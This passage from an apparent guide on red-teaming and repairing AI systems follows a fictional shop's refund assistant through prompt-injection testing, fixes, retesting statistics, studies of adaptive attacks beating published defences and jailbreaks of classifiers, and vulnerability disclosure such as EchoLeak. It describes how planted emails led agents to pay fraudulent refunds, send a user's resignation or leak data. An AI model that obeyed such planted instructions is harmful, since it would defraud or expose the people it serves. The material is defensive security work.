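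The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. At the first design's rate, testers would have expected 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The prizes and questions also changed between rounds, and the filters protected different models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of work. The bounty hunters found none for the third design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

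### What government testers found in 2025

CAISI and its UK counterpart, AISI, tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and both companies published accounts of the repairs that September. One finding closely resembles the refund attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's team at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the full attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

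OpenAI blocked the attack within one business day but does not describe how. It may have needed to correct only one of the two traditional software flaws, which engineers can often do quickly. So the one-day fix is good evidence that OpenAI can respond fast, but it doesn't show that anyone can solve agent hijacking in a day.

AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May to August 2025, its testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave US and UK government testers early versions of its classifiers.

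| Company | Weakness | Fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Software flaws combined with agent hijacking | Not described | One business day |
| OpenAI | Settings that let malicious content in or out without moderation | Changes to the product's configuration | Not published |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring system | Monitoring improved and measured against those jailbreaks | Not published |
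| Anthropic | False notes, such as a claim that a person had reviewed the content, got past the classifiers | Patched, according to Anthropic | Not published |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations | A restructured safeguard architecture | Not published |
| Anthropic | Requests hidden with ciphers and swapped characters | Better detection of disguised content | Not published |
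| Anthropic | Harmful text split into harmless-looking pieces | Targeted changes to the filters | Not published |

The second Anthropic case illustrates the advice to treat weaknesses as classes. Anthropic rebuilt the safeguards to address the underlying kind of weakness instead of blocking only the one jailbreak.

AISI's tests also give some evidence that monitoring helps. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings in the process. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before, but neither company gives success rates from before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much stronger the safeguards became.

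### Hardening a browser agent

OpenAI's Atlas browser has a mode in which ChatGPT reads web pages, clicks and types for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI updated it after an automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the process.

OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, as it later did with GPT-Red. Before choosing its final attack, the attacker could send drafts to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on each one and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This gave OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

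In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI had not seen from its human red team or in outside reports.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against these attacks, concentrating on those that the existing version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. Its engineers also studied the records of successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the safety instructions. OpenAI can also use attacks by real criminals in the same process.

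The cycle deals with new attacks before criminals use them, and it strengthens the model and the surrounding software together. But OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, how many harmless tasks the new agent refuses, or how long the repair took. Training against an automated attacker can also be less effective than hoped if the attacker keeps producing similar attacks, as He and colleagues found with other systems.

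OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. It advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account and to give the agent narrow instructions. It also advises them to check carefully when the agent asks for confirmation before making a purchase or sending an email, which works only if they don't get tired of checking.

### Owners, deadlines and accepted risks

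A red team's report can sit unread if nobody has to act on it, and the White House Accord calls for remedies but sets no deadline. Gekker and colleagues suggest fixing urgent weaknesses within two weeks and high-priority ones within four. They also want rules for when to change the architecture instead of applying a patch, and for what to do about weaknesses that the team found but could not exploit. There is good reason not to ignore such weaknesses, since CAISI's testers at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless.

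Two weeks is enough to correct most code but not to retrain a model. For a model weakness, the deadline should therefore apply to reducing the harm. This week the shop can limit how much the assistant pays out, and it can wait months for a more resistant model.

Each finding also needs an owner with the authority to get it fixed. UK Government Security advises teams to discuss their plans with a senior responsible owner, who can agree that the action is proportionate, and to make sure that developers know what to fix. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* reports that when an organisation decides not to fix something, the NCSC wants the business, not the security team, to own the risk. The shop's engineers can estimate how much a weakness might cost, but the manager responsible for refunds should decide whether the shop can afford it.

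Nucleus Security's *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) Vulnerability Management Guidance 2.0 Checklist* sorts findings into three groups: fix, acknowledge and investigate. To acknowledge a weakness, the organisation records why it can't fix it now and sets a time to review the decision. A signature makes it clear who took the risk. The shop might sort its four findings like this:

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Decision |
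|---|---|---|---|
| One email triggers many small refunds | Head of engineering | Two weeks | Fix |
| The assistant reveals a customer's address | Head of engineering | Two weeks | Fix by requiring a login |
| The clerk approves a false claim | Head of customer service | Four weeks | Fix by showing the clerk the purchase and delivery records |
| The assistant insults the shop in verse | Head of customer service | None | Accept, and review when the model changes |

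### Repairing the refund attack

The refund attack worked in 6% of tries and paid up to $405 each time, so a fraudster who sent 100 such emails could expect up to about $2,400.

On the first day, the head of engineering turns off automatic refunds and sends every claim to the clerk. At four minutes each, 60 claims a day take the clerk four hours, so the shop can't keep this up for long.

By the third day, an engineer has changed the refund tool. Before, the assistant passed it an order number and the tool paid the refund. Now the tool also gets the customer's identity from the shop's login system, which the assistant can't alter, and rejects the claim if the order belongs to another account. Customers who write by email receive a link to log in, because anyone can forge a sender's address. The tool also returns money only to the card or account used to pay for the order. If that card has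 expired, the claim goes to the clerk.

In the second week, the shop adds three mitigations. The tool stops making automatic payments once the day's refunds reach $500. The shop also adds an instruction to the system prompt that the assistant should treat emails as information and never as instructions. Finally, a filter looks for planted instructions and, like the lightweight filter in Anthropic's design, sends suspicious emails for a second look instead of rejecting them. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of 400 harmless emails a day, the clerk has four more to read.

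The shop keeps its predictable order numbers, because its warehouse software depends on them and a guessed number no longer gets anyone a refund. It also tells the model's developer about the planted instruction, since only the developer can retrain the model. The contractors then use their two reserved days to check the repairs before the shop resumes automatic refunds.

The hidden instruction may still make the assistant skip its question in 6% of tries, but the tool will now refuse to refund a stranger's order. Fraudsters can still open an account, buy something for $45, keep it and persuade the assistant to refund them. The $500 limit caps those losses, but it would also delay refunds to honest customers on any day fraudsters used it up.

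The head of customer service accepts this remaining risk in writing. The record describes the weakness, the most it could cost in a day, and the reason for not removing it: sending every claim to the clerk would cost more than the expected fraud. The decision expires after three months, or earlier if the shop changes the model, gives the assistant a new tool or loses more than $1,000 to refund fraud in a month.

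## Checking that a fix works and lasts

When an old attack fails after a repair, the repair may have worked, the attack may have failed by chance, or the repair may block that specific attack and little else. A retest has to show which of these happened. Many published defences stopped known attacks but failed once attackers studied them. Limits enforced by ordinary code have held up better so far. Even a sound repair needs retesting later, because the system changes and attackers improve.

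### The retest in five steps

The shop's contractors have two days to check the repairs to the refund assistant. They test copies of the repaired and old versions side by side.

The contractors first replay the recorded email unchanged. The attack originally worked in 6% of tries, so even without a fix, 20 tries would all fail about 29% of the time (0.94^20). It takes 49 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The contractors also send the email to the old version. If the attack no longer works there, the model's developer may have changed something, and the failures aren't evidence that the fix works. Then they switch off the new filter and replay the email again, because a filter that catches it could hide a mistake in the refund tool's ownership check.

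Next, the contractors reword the email, translate it and move the hidden instruction into an attachment, in case the filter has learned only one wording. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes a similar check on coding agents, in which a planted notice could lead the agents to poison themselves. A warning in the agents' instructions cut the attack's success rate from 41.8% to 0.7%. When synonyms replaced the notice's key words, the rate was 34.6% without the warning and 1.3% with it, so the warning's effect did not depend on the exact words. Another version of the notice worked only 6.5% of the time even without the warning, so a low rate with the warning would have been weak evidence that the defence worked. The contractors try each variation on the old system too, for the same reason.

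In the third step, a contractor tries new attacks on the fix, with access to the new system prompt, the filter's rules and the result of every attempt. Without this step, the shop would rely on a test made up of attacks its engineers already knew when they wrote the fix. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On a small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

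A system that blocks everything would pass all of these tests, so the fourth step is to measure over-refusal and lost usefulness. The contractors send harmless emails, including some that could be mistaken for attacks, such as one that says "please ignore my last message" or one that forwards a scam to ask whether the shop sent it. Models trained to reject planted instructions can learn shortcuts, such as rejecting harmless text because it comes late in the input. The contractors also count how many genuine refunds the assistant completes, since it could answer every email and still complete fewer refunds.

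Finally, the engineers turn the case into a *regression test*, which runs before every later release to check that the old fault has not returned. A new system prompt can undo the repair even after the finding is closed. The test needs the full input, the settings, the number of tries and the highest acceptable number of successful attacks, which is zero for the ownership check.

Regression tests become less informative if developers also train on them. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited training set and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. OpenAI therefore also measures its models on attacks unlike those in training. The shop can do something similar by having the contractors withhold a third of their variations from the engineers who tune the filter.

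### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence for letting attackers study a fix comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
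- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on known attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI also used. In the adaptive attack, a language model kept rewriting the planted text in response to feedback.

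| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

A buyer who tested only the fixed attack would have judged MELON and PIGuard perfect. The other five defences also failed. MetaSecAlign, with a reported attack success rate of 2%, failed in 96% of scenarios. RPO failed against 98% of attacks and Circuit Breakers against all of them, and the researchers got past StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case they tried. On a Llama model, knowing the defence raised the success rate of the attack on MELON from 76% to 95%.

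Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from the number of attempts. The fixed attack was a single template, while the adaptive attacker could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and needed only one to work. But when it succeeded against the defences in the table, it typically needed only 14 to 46 attempts, which a fraudster could make in an evening. Results also depended on the model. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, so some defences reduced the risk. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini as well.

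They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Much of the human advantage came from having many participants. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

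The contest is a poor guide to how much each defence helped. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or the same people may have improved between them, so the higher rate may not mean that Spotlighting made the model weaker. A fair comparison needs the same attackers to put the same effort into both versions.

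### Defences that have held up

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. A planted instruction can't change such a plan, so these designs would have blocked most of their attacks. But they suit fewer tasks.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) object in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that defences outside the model, like the broken defences, have mostly been tested against fixed attacks. They tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of Progent, succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary ones, so it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues call their result one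 small data point, obtained with a weak model and a single handwritten template.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to nine set-ups protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Keeping secrets is probably an easy case for such a filter, because a program can search for known text. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), adaptive attackers failed in all 12 attempts to get an unauthorised action past a boundary that the researchers had proved secure. Twelve failures alone are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%, so most of the assurance comes from the proof.

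In these cases, code outside the model makes the final decision, so the attacker has to find a mistake in the rules or a harmful action the rules allow. When the contractors retest the refund tool, they should therefore try attacks such as finding a second route to a payment or making a false claim about the fraudster's own order.

Trained filters are harder to trust, even after long testing. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026) report that an automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had survived thousands of hours of human red-teaming. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the same attack evaded the latest deployed version 92% to 100% of the time. The attack sets off many warnings while it searches, so Davies and colleagues advise developers to look for patterns across many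 requests as well as checking each one.

### How many tries show an improvement?

Suppose the shop's new filter and system prompt really do reduce how often the assistant skips its question about the customer's name, from 5% of tries to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of tries the contractors need on each version to show this:

tries per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

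Here *p*₁ is the rate before the fix and *p*₂ is the rate after it. The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If *p*₁ is 0.05 and *p*₂ is 0.01, the test needs about 280 tries each on the old and new versions.

Smaller tests can easily mislead. With 100 tries on each version, the contractors might see five successes before the fix and one after it. Even if the fix did nothing, six successes would split at least that favourably about 11% of the time. With 300 tries on each, a drop from 15 successes to three would be very unlikely by chance. The new rate could still be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%, and estimating it to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 tries. These figures assume independent tries, so the contractors need more if they send the same few emails repeatedly.

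A full comparison might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant skips its question: original email | 15 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
| The assistant skips its question: reworded emails | 17 of 300 | 5 of 300 |
| The assistant skips its question: emails written with knowledge of the filter | 18 of 300 | 14 of 300 |
| The tool refunds another customer's order, in all these tries | 50 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
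| Harmless emails sent to the clerk for a second look | 0 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 |
| Genuine claims paid without the clerk's help | 186 of 200 | 165 of 200 |

The filter and the new prompt work well against the original email and its variations, but the drop from 18 to 14 could easily be chance, so the shop should not count on them against anyone who has studied the filter. The ownership check stops the theft even when the assistant is fooled. The drawback is that the clerk now handles about a tenth more of the genuine claims.

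Real before-and-after comparisons can be just as uncertain. Testers found high-risk jailbreaks less than half as often after Anthropic replaced its two separate filters with one. But the counts were small, and if the two designs were equally weak, a result at least this good would still occur about a quarter of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that four jailbreaks that worked on every question took an average of 27 hours to find against the old design, while the only one against the new design took 100 hours. That also suggests an improvement, though it rests on a single jailbreak.

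### Vassilev's theorem

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand every adversarial prompt, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. The proof, by Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unprovable. It uses a later version of Gödel's result that concerns the length of computer programs:

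1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
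3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some *x*. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such an *x*, and print it.
4. That program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for a large *n* it is shorter than *n*. It would have printed a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.
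5. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

If the checker accepts only valid proofs, the argument is sound up to the contradiction, but the conclusion about evasion does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. A filter can reject the prompt without determining that length, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the argument.

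A policy that blocks every message is a simple counterexample. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies and some facts about their shortest programs are unprovable, yet no prompt gets through. A policy that accepts only 100 listed harmless questions also blocks infinitely many prompts and lets no harmful one through. Such systems would be of little use, but they show that the theorem does not imply that a policy can be evaded.

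Vassilev also mentions a more relevant statement, that *x* is an adversarial prompt that is unacceptable under the policy. Filters might have a problem if this statement were unprovable, but the proof doesn't use it. And if the policy is a program that always reaches a decision, anyone can settle the question by running it on *x*.

Real systems accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so Vassilev offers a second theorem for them. Its proof has a further gap, because in one of its two cases the statement about program length is false. Vassilev treats the theorem as satisfied because the checker can't verify the statement, but the theorem also requires the statement to be true.

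The conclusion may still be true of every useful chatbot. Vassilev's informal argument for it is more convincing than the theorem. People can express a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways, and a finite set of rules has to cover them all. The experiments on published defences support this directly.

NIST passes on three pieces of advice from Vassilev, and each has better support than the theorem. The first is to keep red teams constantly searching for new attacks, which makes sense because adaptive attackers broke defences that had passed fixed tests. The second is to keep updating the guardrails. The rapid-response experiments of 2024 support this, since a filter retrained on one example of a jailbreak blocked most similar attacks. The third is to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds, which is sensible whenever the success rate is above zero.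 Vassilev aims to make attacks take more time and money than attackers have, and red teams can measure progress towards this in hours and dollars.

A manager who takes the theorem at face value might also decide not to build a useful guardrail, believing that every guardrail must eventually fail. Vassilev counts ordinary programs that restrict an AI's tools among the guardrails that some prompt can defeat. The refund tool's ownership check is such a program, but no email can make it approve a stranger's order unless its code has a bug.

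### When to test again

A new model version should trigger all five steps, even if the developer says it is more secure. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested several Gemini models at Google DeepMind. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents shared notes while trying to plant an instruction that would make the model use an unrelated tool. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the first 150 attempts, with its external protections switched off.

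| Model under attack | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |

Two of the upgrades brought large improvements, but the one from 3.7 to 3.8 made little difference. The shop can't tell which kind it is getting without testing it.

Giving the assistant a new tool also calls for a retest, starting with the threat model. If the assistant gains the power to change delivery addresses, a fraudster could redirect someone else's parcel without asking for a refund. The old regression tests would all pass, because none of them involves an address.

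A newly published attack or a stronger attacking model can make a system less secure even if the system hasn't changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76% of scenarios against the weaker attacker in the table and in 34% against the stronger one. Gemini 4 Argon showed no weakness until it was attacked by a copy of itself, and its resistance fell from 87% to 66% with up to 320 attempts. Less than 1% of the attacks replayed from Gray Swan's competition had worked on recent Gemini models, so replaying known attacks would have missed the problem. However, the instructions in these tests were harmless, and models may be better at resisting obviously malicious ones. The shop's contractors should try a published attack on the assistant within days, then use it as the starting point for new variations.

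After an incident, the engineers should add the real attack to the regression tests and search the logs for others like it. They should do the same after a near miss, such as when the ownership check rejects a string of claims for strangers' orders. The shop should also set a date for the next test in case none of these happens, because attackers can improve without anyone at the shop noticing. Its written acceptance of the remaining fraud risk expires after three months, which is a convenient time to repeat the adaptive attack.

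## Reporting and disclosing weaknesses

The shop's refund tool now rejects claims for strangers' orders, but planted instructions can still fool the rented model. Other companies use the same model to read their customers' emails, so they and the model's developer need to hear about the attack before fraudsters do. Software companies have long handled such reports through coordinated disclosure. It works well for AI weaknesses that resemble software flaws, but less well for those that nobody can fix or that are dangerous to describe.

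### Who needs to know, and how much

The people who can repair a weakness should usually hear first and get the most detail. For the planted instruction, the order might be:

| Who | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | As soon as the contractors can reproduce the attack | The full technical record, including the email |
| Other developers | When there is reason to think their models share the weakness | The email, or enough detail to test their own models |
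| Businesses that build on the model | When they can do something to protect themselves | The kind of attack, the tools at risk and the limits that help, but not the email |
| Authorities | At once if the law sets a deadline or people are in danger, otherwise when many companies need to coordinate | The harm, how far it reaches and who is dealing with it |
| The public | After a fix or mitigation, or on an agreed date | The kind of weakness, what has changed and what risk remains |

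If fraudsters are already using the attack, businesses need a warning immediately, even if the developer has no fix, because they can turn off automatic refunds in minutes.

### EchoLeak, from report to publication

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the supplier. The supplier confirms it and prepares a fix while the finder keeps quiet, and the two agree on a publication date. If the supplier doesn't respond, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CISA for help, or publish after a deadline, often 90 days.

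Many published flaws get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same number. MITRE helps run the programme and CISA sponsors it. More than 530 organisations can assign numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through this system. Copilot is an assistant that reads a company's emails and files. An outsider could email planted instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could leak confidential data without anyone clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives the dates.

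| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Labs, a security research group, finds the weakness and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April 2025 | Microsoft has begun partial repairs |
| May 2025 | Microsoft completes the fix on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft's advisory and Aim Labs' research appear |

Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral credit the disclosure with preventing harm. They are probably right, although customers were unknowingly exposed for about four months, and victims would have seen no sign of an attack.

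The case was also fairly easy to coordinate because Microsoft controlled the whole product. The attack had to get past a filter for planted instructions and two ordinary software controls on links and images, so Microsoft could block it without making the model better at recognising hostile text. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that came from the same underlying weakness. A phishing email could make the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. A researcher reported that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

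### Why AI weaknesses are harder to disclose

A software flaw is usually in one product or shared component, but an attack on a language model may work on models from several developers. Sinha and colleagues cite an attack that extracted training data. Its discoverers told OpenAI, which patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too. Telling every developer at once could prevent this. But each additional recipient could leak the details, and developers may be reluctant to share their weaknesses with competitors.

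Details of a weakness are normally published after it is fixed, but some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, may never be fixed. In its policy on assigning CVE numbers, OpenAI (2025) asks reporters to keep details private until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", and then to agree with it on a publication date. This allows disclosure without a complete fix, but the policy sets no deadline for the solution or mitigation. A reporter could ask for a fixed date on which to publish at least the kind of weakness and how users can protect themselves.

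Some details of a weakness remain dangerous after the developer fixes it. A universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about biological weapons might work on another model with small changes, and the answers could help an attacker directly. The tester should send the prompt and answers only to the developer and, where necessary, to government specialists. Other developers can start from a description of the technique.

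Testers can keep details secret and still prove later what they knew. Anthropic (2026) does this for flaws it finds in other people's software by publishing *hash commitments*. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of it changes the code. Once the details are public, anyone can recalculate the code to check that Anthropic has not altered them. Until then, outsiders cannot judge the quality of the finding.

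The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't update other people's copies, so a public warning may alert attackers to a weakness that will remain in some copies for years. Staying silent also leaves users exposed, because attackers may find the weakness by studying their own copies. Before publishing, the developer can warn companies that host the model so they can add filters or switch to a newer version.

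### A new centre or existing channels?

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three changes to how outsiders report AI flaws:

- Testers would use a standard flaw report, covering matters such as the system version, how to reproduce the problem and which policy it breaks.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise legal protection to testers who follow the rules in good faith.
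- A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer affected.

They use "flaw" broadly, so a report could cover discriminatory answers as well as stolen data.

A standard form would help software maintainers. At a forum in July 2026, they complained about duplicates, false alarms and AI-written reports so long that real flaws were hard to assess (CVE Program (2026)). They asked for the minimum detail needed to reproduce a problem, with a test and a proposed fix where possible. The shop's contractors could follow this advice by sending the developer one report for each attack strategy, with the best examples, instead of hundreds of similar emails.

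Sinha and colleagues agree on legal protection and clear rules, but they generally favour building on cybersecurity and would extend its disclosure channels to AI. This is already partly possible, because CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* includes AI. CISA aims to give reporters, suppliers and service providers the same information at the same time, much as the proposed centre would.

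Existing channels are probably enough for reporting the shop's planted instruction, since the attack threatens money and customer data. They are poorly suited to a jailbreak that produces dangerous advice without breaking into a system. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and directs people to separate channels for safety reports, and those reports don't automatically reach other developers.

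A new centre or a specialist team at CISA could fill this gap. Either would need secure storage, the trust of competing companies, and experts who can judge dangerous answers. If CISA extended its process, people who find a weakness would not have to decide whether it counts as AI or software before reporting it. The case for a separate centre is stronger for flaws such as discrimination, which security staff have less experience handling.

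### Legal protection and bounties

An independent tester, unlike a contractor with a client's written permission, may risk a lawsuit or lose access to the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI had extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities, while Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion over whether a tester had acted in good faith. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that leading providers' usage policies still often gave good-faith security researchers no protection.

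General disclosure guidelines described by CPO Magazine recommend that organisations promise such researchers they will not face action under hacking laws, and state how long reports must stay private. But a company's promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the researcher touches.

New US state laws may not help security researchers much. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that none of the ten frontier AI bills it examines protects AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but one in Michigan lists a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" among the critical risks that developers must plan for. Developers might respond by blocking legitimate testers whose work looks like an attack, including red teams that use AI agents.

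Bounty programmes cover only some weaknesses. OpenAI may pay for security flaws submitted through its bug bounty. Google's AI bounty programme, opened in October 2025, pays for attacks that make its products take harmful actions, but not for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks in separate programmes, such as its tests of Constitutional Classifiers. A tester should therefore check a programme's scope and legal terms before starting. If the shop's contractors accidentally find a jailbreak for weapons advice, they should stop, save the evidence securely and use the developer's safety channel, because the shop's permission doesn't cover further attempts.

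### AI companies in the CVE programme

On 14 April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads vulnerability coordination at CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's article, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), is more definite than her words, but the programme had announced a follow-up pilot by early August.

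The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* allows selected AI companies to assign CVE numbers to flaws that they find using their own models. These are mostly flaws in other people's software, so the pilot does little for someone reporting a weakness in an AI model. A person must validate each finding, and the company must notify the supplier before publishing and propose a fix where feasible. If the supplier can assign its own CVE numbers, the AI company must let it do so. Otherwise, the AI company may assign a number and publish the record after 72 hours if no one else has done so.

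Three days is very little time for a volunteer project to repair a serious flaw. Under the terms, companies should also minimise avoidable exposure to unpatched flaws, so the rule should not become a three-day deadline for repairs, though it could be clearer.

The pilot lasts six months and ends with a formal review. It does not change the rules for existing members, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August. On 19 August, the board asked a small group to look into scope, duplicate findings and credit, according to that day's minutes.

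OpenAI could already assign CVE numbers for its own products before Cerkovnik spoke. Under its November 2025 policy on security flaws reported by outsiders, OpenAI generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. Microsoft did assign one to EchoLeak, even though customers had nothing to install. A similar weakness in an OpenAI service might never appear in the CVE catalogue, so a buyer can't treat a short list of CVEs as evidence that an AI product is secure.

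The government's clearinghouse for software flaws, ordered in June 2026, also concentrates on flaws that AI finds. It launched in July under the name Gold Eagle (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had overstated what the clearinghouse could do, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

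Finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to software maintainers, who had patched 629, or about one in eight. Some reports were recent and some may have been false alarms, but faster reporting alone would not produce many more repairs.

### What a public summary should contain

An outsider reading about a red-team test needs to know what the testers tried, what they found and whether the repairs worked, but doesn't need a working attack. The shop could publish the following, using the invented figures from its test and retest:

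| Item | Public summary for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Question and adversary | Could a fraudster with an email account, a few days and up to $1,000 get an undue refund or another customer's data? |
| Testers | Two named outside contractors, paid by the shop, and any other work they do for it |
| System | The whole assistant, with its version and date. Most tests used a copy with all safeguards on |
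| Access and effort | Ten working days for each contractor, the first four with an outsider's access and the rest with the system prompt, code and logs |
| Main finding | One email could trigger several small refunds for other people's orders. It worked in 12 of 200 tries |
| Other findings | The number at each level of severity, and how many remain open |
| Repair | The refund tool now checks who placed the order, with the date of the change |
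| Retest | The tool paid none of 900 fraudulent claims. Emails written with knowledge of the new filter still misled the assistant in 14 of 300 tries |
| Cost to customers | The assistant paid 165 of 200 genuine claims without the clerk's help, down from 186 |
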